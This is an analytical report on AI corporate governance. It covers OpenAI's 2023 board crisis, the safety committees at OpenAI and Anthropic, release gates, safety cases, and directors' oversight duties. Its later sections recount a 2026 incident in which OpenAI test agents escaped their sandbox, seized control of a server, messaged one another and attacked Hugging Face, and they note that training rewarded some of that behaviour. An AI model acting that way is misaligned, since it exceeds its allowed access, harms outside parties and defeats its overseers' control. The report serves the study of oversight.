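Sutskever had compiled a 52-page memo at the request of the three outside directors. It began by accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, undermining his executives and setting them against each other. Sutskever sent it only to those directors, in a disappearing email, because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions if he heard about them.

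Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever admitted in his deposition that he had not checked several of her claims with the people involved, and said he had since learned how important firsthand knowledge was. The directors seem to have had serious complaints from two of the company's most senior people, but they had done much less to check whether each complaint would hold up if disputed.

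Sutskever's testimony deserves some weight because parts of it went against his own interests. *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026) reports that he held $4 billion in vested OpenAI shares when he voted to dismiss Altman. He still had a large stake when he testified, and thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers, so he had little financial reason to repeat accusations against its chief executive. His criticism of the board's process is less surprising, since it helped OpenAI's case.

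The new board commissioned its own investigation. A special committee of directors hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023, and its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. The summary that OpenAI published in March 2024 contains findings that help each side:

- The old board's public statement had accurately described its decision and its reasons.
- The directors had acted within their broad discretion, but Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him.
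- They had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry, without warning important stakeholders and without letting Altman respond.
- They had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not expected it to destabilize the company.

Taylor told reporters that the review also found that the old board had acted in good faith, according to O'Brien and Hadero. The committee answered to a board created by the deal for Altman's return, and OpenAI released a summary rather than the underlying evidence. The findings in the old directors' favor are therefore more convincing than the committee's full confidence in Altman.

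### Did the dismissal concern safety?

WilmerHale found that the board's decision to dismiss Altman did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. When Shear took over, he wrote publicly that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Murati, whose complaints had contributed to the memo, testified that her concerns were "completely management related."

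A board that oversees safety depends on what the chief executive tells it. If Toner is right that Altman gave directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, they could not have known whether those processes worked. McCauley testified that she doubted the nonprofit board was exercising meaningful oversight at a time when the stakes for AI safety were about to get much higher.

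Musk's lawyers alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom they paid to testify as an expert on nonprofits, said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He was assuming that the allegation was true, but Sutskever, whose memo covered the episode, conceded that he didn't know whether the model had been reviewed or whether Altman had opposed a review.

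On this evidence, the directors dismissed Altman because they no longer believed him, and his honesty mattered so much to them partly because of safety. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever all described a loss of trust rather than an attempt to stop a training run or a release. The case is therefore evidence about a board's power over a chief executive, and only indirect evidence about what happens when someone objects to training or releasing a model.

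The outcome may still have affected safety. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for more advanced AI, testified that she worried the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced.

### Why the decision lasted five days

Even after Sutskever changed sides, the other three directors had a majority on the four-person board. They could legally have kept Shear and let the staff leave, but they gave in because the company would have had almost no employees left.

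Microsoft made that prospect realistic. Within 24 hours of the dismissal, it had finished the legal work for a new subsidiary that could hire Altman, Brockman and many of their colleagues, according to The American Bazaar. Without that offer, several hundred people would have had to find new employers separately, or wait for Altman to raise money and find computing power. OpenAI depended on Microsoft for both. Sutskever explained at the trial why this mattered: "If there is no funding, there is no big computer."

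Nadella also had reasons to be careful. According to GeekWire, he testified that Microsoft had taken "a massive dependency on OpenAI" because it could not build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself. He never publicly threatened to cut off OpenAI's computing, and on 19 November he said that Microsoft remained committed to the partnership. The job offer put enough pressure on OpenAI without such a threat. To withstand it, OpenAI would have needed either a second supplier and enough cash to rebuild, or a contract that stopped Microsoft from hiring its staff. Such a contract might have been hard to enforce in California, where the law strongly protects employees' freedom to change jobs.

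The employees' shares gave them another reason to want Altman back. OpenAI was about to let staff sell shares at a valuation of more than $80 billion, which would have made key employees' stakes worth over $10 million each, according to the newsletter SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis assumed at the time that the dismissal had ended the sale. It is unclear how many employees acted for this reason. They also liked Altman, feared for their projects and had heard almost nothing from the board. Sutskever, who had far more at stake than most of them, said he had not worried about losing his equity. The directors could have weakened this motive by waiting until the sale closed, or by getting the buyers to promise to go ahead under a new chief executive.

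The lack of a prepared successor did at least as much damage. Murati had agreed to serve as interim chief executive, but according to Toner, she wanted the board to legitimize the decision first, while the board needed her to legitimize it. Toner said that Murati had waited to see "which way the wind would blow" without realizing that her own choice would decide the outcome. By Sunday, Murati was texting Altman about how to get him back. She had also told Microsoft that she would not put her name to the board's statement.

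Shear was an outsider with no following inside OpenAI, so he could not make up for losing Murati. The board needed someone the staff already trusted, who knew the reasons for the dismissal and had promised to defend them on the first day. Finding that person would have meant telling more people in advance, and Sutskever reasonably feared that Altman would stop the plan if he heard of it. But the directors had told Murati enough to appoint her, and they could have asked whether she would explain her own complaints to her colleagues.

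The board's silence made this worse. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to tell them about an "evil coup." The directors had 52 pages of accusations but gave the staff little more than a sentence. They could have put Toner's later examples, such as the board learning about ChatGPT on Twitter, in a short email without exposing Murati as a source. The examples might not have persuaded most employees, but some would probably have waited before signing a letter against the directors if they had known the directors' reasons. The directors may have feared a defamation suit, but they could have asked a lawyer to check the examples before the announcement.

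Sutskever then changed sides, which left the other three directors without the only board member who still worked with the staff every day. Executives had told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that destroying the company would go against its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner answered that letting the company collapse could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine agreeing in extreme circumstances, but not in those of November 2023. For the dismissal to last, all four directors would have needed to decide beforehand how much damage to the company they would accept. Sutskever said he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, so he had probably never expected to face that choice.

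### Could a better-prepared board have succeeded?

One reading is that no board can enforce a mission against a developer's investors and employees. In *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*, Meyer (2023) called the result close to ideal for OpenAI's largest investor. Toner and McCauley later moved toward this reading, arguing in a May 2024 article for The Economist that AI companies cannot reliably govern themselves under the pressure of profit. Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter* mentions the article.

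On this view, better preparation would only have delayed the outcome, because a clearer explanation would not have changed the value of employees' shares or OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft's computers. Murati texted Altman during the crisis that the directors didn't care if everyone quit, but the board still gave way two days later.

The other reading is that the board's power was workable but the directors used it badly. WilmerHale's findings about the rushed process support this, as does Sutskever's view that the board rushed because it was inexperienced. Boards can remove famous founders, as Uber's directors and investors did when they pushed out Travis Kalanick in 2017. But Uber's largest investors wanted Kalanick to go, so his departure is little evidence of what happens when a board acts against its investors.

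One case can't settle whether poor preparation or financial dependence mattered more, because the board had both problems. Poor preparation better explains the speed of the collapse. Two of the three most senior executives below Altman had supplied the complaints against him, and both ended up signing the letter for his return. Money doesn't fully explain why the board lost their support within three days; it had also made mistakes. But financial dependence probably did limit what better preparation could have achieved. With Murati's open support and a better explanation, the directors might have kept enough staff to negotiate a different chief executive, but they could hardly have chosen one whom Microsoft refused to work with.

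The negotiations over the new board show how much an investor can influence a board without having a vote. Altman and Microsoft executives discussed possible directors by text message, and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, according to documents that GeekWire reported. Nadella testified that he had objected to her and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to competitors. He said that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. Neither Greene nor Gordon joined. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella had suggested, became a director in March 2024. Microsoft also got a non-voting observer's seat, which it gave up that July.

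### Who could reverse a decision within a week

The same test works at any developer. If the board makes a decision that the chief executive opposes, the test is who could force the board to back down within a week.

| Who | How they could do it | OpenAI in November 2023 | What to check elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A director | Change sides | Sutskever did, though the other three still had a majority | The margin of the vote, and who would be under most pressure |
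| Whoever elects the board | Replace directors | Nobody outside the board could | Whether a controlling shareholder can act without calling a meeting |
| Staff | Threaten to leave together | At least 95% signed | Whether one employer could hire them all, and whether a share sale is pending |
| A main investor or supplier | Hire the staff, or withhold money or computing | Microsoft offered jobs | How many suppliers the company has and how long its cash would last |
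| The chief executive's replacement | Refuse to carry out the decision | Murati worked to bring Altman back | Whether that person has agreed to defend the decision in public |

Courts and regulators can also undo a board's decision, but they seldom act within a week unless someone brings them an emergency request.

GeekWire reported that OpenAI and Microsoft have since amended their partnership so that OpenAI can offer its products through any cloud provider. This makes OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft. The nonprofit also now has a large financial stake and formal commitments to regulators. But a popular chief executive could still leave with the staff, and a rival with enough computing power could offer to hire them, as Microsoft did.

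Directors who doubt a model's safety have a better chance of holding out if they order more tests than if they dismiss the chief executive who wants to release it. Employees who would follow a dismissed chief executive to another company are much less likely to resign over a two-week delay, and investors would find it harder to justify emergency measures. But if the directors can't believe the chief executive's account of the tests, a delay may not solve their problem.

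## Who sits on the board and its safety committee

Directors need to know that earlier tests fell short before they can order more. Most boards assign this kind of review to a committee, a few directors who meet separately, read more than their colleagues and report back to the full board. Audit committees review a company's accounts, and OpenAI and Anthropic each have a committee that reviews safety.

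Several features of a committee could affect what happens when an objection reaches it.

| Feature | What to ask | Where to look |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independence | Does the member work for the company or owe the seat to its chief executive? | Board announcements, proxy statements |
| Technical knowledge | Could the member spot a weak test without help? | Publications and past jobs |
| Financial interest | Does the member own shares, or run a business that trades with the developer? | Related-party disclosures, customer lists |
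| Time | What other jobs does the member have, and how often does the committee meet? | Proxy statements, biographies |
| Access | Can the committee question staff without executives in the room, and hire its own experts? | The committee's charter |
| Power | Does it approve decisions or only recommend? | The charter, agreements with regulators |

People who do well on all of these are hard to find. Those who understand frontier models best have usually worked at a developer, and many own shares in one. Someone without such ties often needs the company's staff to explain the test results.

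### OpenAI's committee, with and without Altman

OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024. Morris (2024) reported in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* that the company had dissolved its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people, less than ten days earlier. The first directors on the committee were Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, the lawyer Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman. According to OpenAI (2024), their job was to make recommendations to the full board. The newsletter Obsolete reported that five senior employees also belonged to the committee, including the chief scientist and the head of security.

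That committee had plenty of technical knowledge, but the people who had it worked for Altman, who was helping to review his own company's decisions. Three of the five employees had left OpenAI or changed roles by April 2025.

Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the US National Security Agency, joined the committee in June 2024. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and studies how to make models resist attack, followed in August. Altman was still a member when OpenAI announced Kolter's appointment, but in September the company made Kolter chair and took Altman off the committee. OpenAI declined to tell Obsolete why he had left. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed, so the committee no longer included any employees. The company said the committee could delay a release.

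Employees still do the first review. OpenAI (2025) described a staff Safety Advisory Group that assesses risks and makes recommendations to the company's leaders, while the committee oversees major releases. The staff group and the executives have usually formed a view by the time a question reaches the directors.

The committee gained a second AI researcher in September 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano. He helped invent the technique of training models on people's ratings of their answers, left OpenAI in 2021 and later worked on the US government's testing of AI models. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at about 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He also wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

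Christiano sits on the foundation's board and is only an observer on the company's, so he appears to be the second separate director OpenAI promised the attorneys general it would have by late October 2026. The California agreement calls for a "current" director of the nonprofit in addition to Kolter, which, read strictly, might mean someone who was already serving in 2025. The Delaware version doesn't include the word "current", and it would be surprising if either regulator objected to him.

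### The powers in the 2025 agreements

Several details in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) make the committee's power to halt a release stronger than it first sounds.

The committee can hold back a model even when it is below the danger thresholds in OpenAI's own rules. Without that power, an executive could answer any objection by pointing out that the model had passed. If the committee agrees with a researcher that the misuse tests were too short to find anything, it can legally hold the model back despite its passing score.

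OpenAI also agreed to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. The company must supply the foundation, free of charge, with the staff, models and other resources the foundation reasonably needs. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. OpenAI must warn the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority. A San Francisco court hears any dispute over the agreement.

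The largest uncertainty is how far the approval right extends. The committee has express power to halt releases. According to the summary in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), it oversees development as well as deployment, which might let it stop a training run or a dangerous internal test. The contract would settle this, but OpenAI hasn't published it. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups that monitor the agreements, the company also hasn't explained which decisions it treats as safety decisions. CalMatters (2025) asked OpenAI how it would protect the foundation's independence and got no reply.

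The overlap between the two boards also limits the committee's power. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman sit on the company's board as well. If all three are still on the committee, they outnumber its other two members, Kolter and Christiano.

### Has the committee overruled management?

The best evidence is Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, which Not For Private Gain quotes from the trial transcript. Kolter said "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models." He added that the committee had asked for more data before its final review many other times, and that this had also delayed models. He said nobody had pushed back.

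If he is right, the committee has changed what OpenAI did on more than two occasions. He was under oath, but he was describing his own committee's work in a case where his account helped OpenAI. The public doesn't know which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or whether anyone found a problem during the extra time.

No public record shows the committee overruling management. It could do so only if an executive resisted, and Kolter described no such resistance. Executives may have complied because they knew the committee could insist, in which case its power works well without open conflict. Or the committee may have asked only for delays that caused the company little trouble. Outsiders would learn more from one contested case, documented with dates and minutes, than from many uncontested ones. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose when and how the committee has used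 its authority, and to do so in the annual mission report that the agreements require.

Cadena 3's *OpenAI incorpora a un destacado investigador crítico de la IA*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch, describes the committee as having the final say on releases such as GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model OpenAI launched in September 2026. That power makes the committee's resources important, but its members are part-time, and Kolter also runs a university department. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the foundation employs anyone to help oversee the company, although it has hired people to make grants. When lawyers at the trial asked Taylor, who chairs the foundation, whether the nonprofit had its own safety researchers, he replied that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety," although the foundation's committee exists to check the company's safety work.

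### Anthropic and the larger companies

Anthropic's safety and risk committee had two members when the company filed to go public in October 2026: Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to Reuters. Neither is an Anthropic executive. Narasimhan trained as a doctor and runs the drug company Novartis, so he has experience judging whether test results are good enough to sell a risky product. Liddell was previously chief financial officer of Microsoft and of General Motors. Neither has done AI research, so they probably depend more on Anthropic's staff to interpret test results than Kolter and Christiano do on OpenAI's. If the two members disagree, neither can outvote the other.

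Zvi Mowshowitz called the Long-Term Benefit Trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body." The same description seems to fit the committee. The trust could change that by choosing a director with a technical background when it next fills a seat.

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on the board committee that nominates directors, so she helps choose some of the people who supervise her. Stock exchange rules normally reserve seats on that committee for independent directors, but Anthropic is exempt as a controlled company.

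Directors who want to delay a model must also consider how the founders could respond. The founders could try to dissolve the trust, which requires the approval of all seven and a majority of the shareholder vote, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Such agreement is hard to get, so this is probably a threat for extreme cases. Anthropic also has no equivalent of OpenAI's agreement with an attorney general, so readers can check the safety committee's charter to see whether the committee can approve releases or only review them.

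Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft listed no board committee devoted to AI safety in their proxy statements up to 2025. At Alphabet and Meta, AI risks fell to the full board and to committees that also oversee the accounts, data security and legal compliance. Microsoft gave responsible AI to its Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee. Trillium Asset Management, an investment firm, asked Alphabet's shareholders in 2024 to add AI to the audit committee's charter. Alphabet's directors opposed the proposal, arguing that their oversight was already adequate, and it failed. Google DeepMind has a Responsibility and Safety Council, but executives chair it, so it is part of management and does not provide independent oversight.

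A general committee may have only an hour to cover a dozen subjects, and its members were probably chosen for their knowledge of finance. But public companies disclose who sits on each committee and how often it meets, which OpenAI doesn't have to do.

### What the law expects directors to monitor

Delaware law gives directors a personal reason to set up a committee. In 1996, in a case about the healthcare company Caremark, the state's Court of Chancery wrote that directors must try in good faith to create a system that informs them of serious risks of wrongdoing. Under later rulings, directors breach this duty of oversight if they make no real effort to create such a system, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its warnings. Either breach counts as disloyalty, and a company can't excuse directors from paying damages for disloyalty as it can for carelessness. For two decades, judges dismissed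 nearly every lawsuit of this kind.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's case against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries go ahead. The Texas ice cream maker had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Its board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety and no rule requiring managers to report bad results. Managers had received troubling test results, but the board minutes the shareholder obtained gave no sign that directors heard about them. The company argued that it had followed food regulations and that managers ran safety programs. The court held that neither fact showed the directors themselves had tried to monitor the most important risk at a company that made only ice cream.

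The Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft killed 346 people. Boeing's audit committee handled risk in general, but no committee was responsible for aircraft safety. The board didn't discuss safety regularly and had no system for receiving employees' safety complaints. After the first crash, the directors relied on management's reassurances and treated the crash largely as a publicity problem. They later settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. Both courts were deciding whether the lawsuits could continue, so they assumed the shareholders' allegations were true and didn't find any director liable.

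A committee that meets regularly and keeps minutes makes the first kind of claim very hard to win, even if the committee does its job badly. In 2022 the same court dismissed a case against directors of SolarWinds, a software company that hackers had used to reach its customers. The board had assigned cybersecurity to committees. According to the complaint, they didn't report to the board on the subject for more than two years. The judge thought this was poor oversight but not bad faith. A developer could therefore create a safety committee mainly to protect its directors.

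Minutes can also help an advocate, because they prove what directors knew. If the minutes record that a testing team warned of a dangerous fault and the directors approved the release without asking a question, a shareholder can begin to build the second kind of claim. A written warning that reaches the committee is therefore much more useful to an advocate than a conversation with an executive. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the court added that senior executives also have oversight duties, including reporting serious warnings to the board.

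Shareholder lawsuits over this duty have limits at AI developers. Judges apply the duty most readily when a company has broken a law, and many of AI developers' safety promises have been voluntary. Any damages go to the company, not to the people it harmed. Microsoft is incorporated in Washington state and SpaceX in Texas, so Delaware's rulings don't bind them. The OpenAI Foundation has no shareholders who could sue.

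### Risk officers and bank losses

There are too few AI developers to test whether safety committees work, but economists have studied something similar in banks. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013) scored just over 70 of the largest listed US bank holding companies on their risk controls. The score covered whether a bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was a senior executive and among the five best paid, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. It also covered how often the board's risk committee met and whether its independent members had banking experience.

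Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and better returns during it. They also had lower tail risk, which the economists measured as a bank's average share price loss on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about 12 days. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score was also linked to lower tail risk the following year.

A cautious chief executive might both pay the risk officer well and avoid dangerous loans, in which case the officer's standing would be a result of that caution and not the reason for the safer lending. Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed this by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of fixed differences between banks, but a new chief executive could still have changed both things at once. Their score also combines pay, rank and committee work, so it doesn't show which of these a developer should copy. And banks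 lose money often enough for economists to count the losses, whereas the accidents that worry AI researchers most may happen once or never.

*Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Bernadette Minton, Jérôme Taillard and Rohan Williamson, 2014) found that US banks whose independent directors knew more about finance took more risk before the financial crisis and did worse during it. Those directors may have understood the risks and accepted them for the sake of shareholders' returns. Technical knowledge helps a director see a danger, but whether the director then acts depends on what he or she wants. Christiano's public statement of his fears is therefore at least as informative as his research record about whether he would act.

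### What directors don't see

Critics of safety committees argue that even capable directors lack the information to do the job, and OpenAI's history offers support. Shivon Zilis, a former director, backed Toner's complaint that the board had no warning of ChatGPT's launch, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Mira Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a model to skip an internal safety review, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. If a chief technology officer can get false information about a review, so can a professor who visits for committee meetings. A former employee told Obsolete that even inside OpenAI, "I could never really tell what we had promised, if we had done it."

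The problem continued under the new board. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal security test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain's account describes several earlier points when a committee might have stepped in. In May, staff noticed agents from separate tests exchanging messages. On 27 June, employees linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that it didn't need to be stopped. On 7 July, the company resumed testing, three days after agents crashed an internal server. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about any of this in time.

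Kolter's right to information might not have helped, because it entitles him only to what the company's directors receive. He wouldn't learn about anything executives didn't tell them. The foundation's right to request staff is more promising, because a few engineers working for the committee could read incident logs themselves. The foundation has had that right since 2025 but, as far as outsiders can tell, hasn't used it for this purpose.

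### Ethics boards and internal audit

In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024), AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett recommends a more permanent remedy: a team inside the company that is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board. Banks and most large public companies already have one. The auditors would check whether safety tests happened as described, whether staff followed the safety framework and whether the board's picture of the risks is accurate, but they wouldn't repeat the tests. They could also receive reports from employees who don't trust their managers. Schuett acknowledges that such a team could give directors false confidence, and that few people know both auditing and frontier AI. If the chief executive can dismiss the head of the team, its reports will probably become less critical over time.

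*How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (2023), by Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier, covers a different body. An ethics board is a group, usually of outsiders, that reviews a company's plans but isn't part of the board of directors. The paper divides its design into five choices: its responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions and whether they bind the company, and its resources. A company can appoint an ethics board quickly and fill it with specialists who would never qualify as directors. But corporate law gives an ethics board no power, so only a contract or the company's charter can make its decisions binding.

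In 2022 the AI ethics board of Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, voted 8–4 against a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. Weeks later, after a school shooting in Texas, the chief executive announced plans to develop such drones for schools anyway. He paused the project within days amid public criticism, and nine members of the ethics board resigned.

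## Who can stop a training run or a release

Axon's chief executive could ignore the ethics board because its vote was only advisory. A release gate, by contrast, is an approval a model must have before it moves to its next stage of training or use. Developers describe many steps as approvals, but some of them can't stop a training run or a release. Knowing who prepares the evidence, who decides, and who can waive or rewrite the rule helps distinguish those steps from release gates.

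The outcome also depends on what happens if the decision-maker does nothing. If a model ships unless a committee objects within five days, it will ship without review when the committee is too busy to look at it. But if the committee has to approve the launch, the launch will be delayed until the committee has time.

### The route to release at OpenAI

*Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, is OpenAI's most recent description of its procedure. A model passes through three stages. In research, staff train and test it in sandboxes, which are computing environments closed off from other systems. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. In external deployment, customers get it. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next, so an unreviewed model should stay at its current stage.

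OpenAI's staff Safety Advisory Group can't stop a model by itself. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's published rules on dangerous capabilities, the company's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported in April 2025 that Sandhini Agarwal, a long-serving employee, chaired the group and that its leaders served one-year terms. Rotating leaders brings in fresh judgment, but someone who will soon return to an ordinary job under the same executives may hesitate to oppose them.

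In the November account, OpenAI wrote that the results of its stage reviews "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. If that wording is exact, a model can pass a stage without the group seeing the results, and whoever decides when to consult the group holds part of the group's power.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two danger thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Until the summer of 2026, the framework's main requirement therefore did not apply to a High model that OpenAI never planned to release.

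OpenAI's leadership can waive a safeguard by rejecting the advisory group's recommendation. According to The Decoder, OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protection. OpenAI promised to announce any such change publicly, which would at least let critics respond.

The board committee can halt a release even after leadership has approved it. If the committee doesn't respond, whether the release can go ahead depends on the unpublished contract that covers the committee's approval right.

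### Safety cases

In 2026, OpenAI added safety cases to its reviews. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Operators of dangerous machinery have written them for decades. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

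Suppose a team writes a safety case for a training run. The team claims that the model can't reach the internet, and argues that it would have to get through three separate barriers to do so. The evidence is a week of tests in which other models tried to break through each barrier and failed. A colleague who doubts the claim can challenge a particular step, perhaps by showing that one stolen password opens all three barriers. Without a safety case, she would have to argue that the run feels dangerous, and the team could start it while she collected her evidence.

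Raj (2026) reported in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI's new rules require an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent, using tools to complete a task. The agent is supposed to stay idle until someone approves the safety case. The value of this rule depends heavily on who the approver is, because letting a team approve its own safety case adds paperwork without an independent check.

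Aviation shows how badly a safety case can go wrong. In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the engineers who wrote the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the danger that destroyed it.

OpenAI acknowledges that safety cases are an immature method. On 29 September, it published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for success. It called safety cases "an aspirational north star" at the time, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Six weeks later, approved safety cases were a condition for running agents. Either the company worked very quickly, or the first approved cases fall well short of the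 ones it hopes to write.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under the version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in force in 2025, staff tested each model for dangerous capabilities and wrote up the results. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether the model could go ahead. The officer's job is to make sure the company follows the policy. Jared Kaplan, who took the role in 2024, is also a co-founder and the chief science officer. He has the knowledge and standing to stop a model, but he also helps lead the research that produces it.

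*All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of the companies' 2025 rules posted on the forum LessWrong, lists escalation of high-risk cases to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust as part of Anthropic's policy. The two executives had to share their decision with both bodies before going ahead but didn't need their consent, so a launch could proceed if the board said nothing.

Google DeepMind's rules require approval of a response plan once tests show that a model has reached an alert threshold. The same comparison quotes Google's list of possible approvers, which doesn't include Alphabet's board: the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council "and/or" the Google Trust & Compliance Council. Google can choose which of these councils approve the plan.

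| Gate | Who prepares the evidence | Who decides | If they do nothing | Who can change the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI stage review | Research and safety teams | Safety reviewers, sometimes with the advisory group | The model stays at its stage | Management |
| OpenAI Preparedness Framework | Safety Advisory Group | Leadership | The model waits | Management |
| OpenAI board committee | Company staff | The committee | Depends on an unpublished contract | OpenAI, after warning the attorney general |
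| Anthropic executives (2025 rules) | Testing teams | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The model waits | The board, after consulting the trust |
| Anthropic board and trust (2025 rules) | The two executives | Neither body; both receive the decision | The launch goes ahead | The board |
| Google DeepMind | Its own staff | One or more company councils | The plan waits | Google |

### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

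None of OpenAI's release gates covered the model that did most of the damage in July 2026, because the company never intended to release it. Staff were testing the internal research model's hacking ability with some safeguards deliberately switched off, so the decision that mattered was whether to keep running the tests.

Staff had seen agents do more than exchange messages. According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents had reached the internet from inside their sandbox by 26 May, and an internal team noticed forbidden access at about that time. On 27 June, the on-call staff let the hacking test continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the server that had crashed. They took it offline, withdrew the agents' passwords and added new restrictions, but testing resumed two days later, and the attack on Hugging Face began within days.

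In Schumaker's terms, the June alert reached the agenda because staff took it up, considered stopping the test and decided not to. The July discovery produced an output because the company shut down a server and changed its settings, but these steps were too narrow to prevent what followed. Nobody had to approve a safety argument before the tests could continue, so the person who wanted to stop them had to show that stopping was necessary, probably without much time or a full view of the problem.

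OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' communication in early July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as an ordinary customer worried about its own data. Another internal alert came on 19 July, and on 20 July staff connected the attack to OpenAI's own tests. Executives received regular reports once the company understood the scale of the problem.

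This was a failure of governance as well as security, because people inside the company had seen much of the danger in time. OpenAI wrote that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response" (quoted by Metz and Stone in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*). Continuing the work may also have made the model worse, since Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported evidence that OpenAI's training had inadvertently rewarded some of the behavior that contributed to the incident.

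This may not have been obvious in June, because responders to security alerts see many false alarms and agents in a hacking test are supposed to attack things. That difficulty is a reason to decide before a test which events must stop it. By 5 July, the responders had evidence of a serious compromise, and two days was very little time to rule out another.

### The pauses of July and August

OpenAI stopped the hacking tests on 20 July. It reported that it had shut down all work with the same family of research models by 23 July, though staff found one more copy running on 29 July. On 25 July, it stopped all training of the model mainly responsible and of models derived from it.

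OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in RL training on its latest models intended for release. The largest planned RL run stayed on hold. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI had also suspended research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, and then cleared them one by one.

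A second reason for caution came on 6 August, when OpenAI staff concluded they could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, an upcoming model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced this the next day. The company told the White House it would delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It restarted the largest run on 28 August. On 1 September it classified Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It began the rollout two days later.

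In its two posts about the two-week pause, OpenAI didn't say who ordered it. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quoted two senior people defending the slowdown. Amelia Glaese, vice president of research and safety, said teams would have to bring their training runs up to the new requirements, however long it took, and "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads." Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, spoke of great urgency. Their support suggests that the research leadership accepted the pause, but either might have been explaining someone else's decision.

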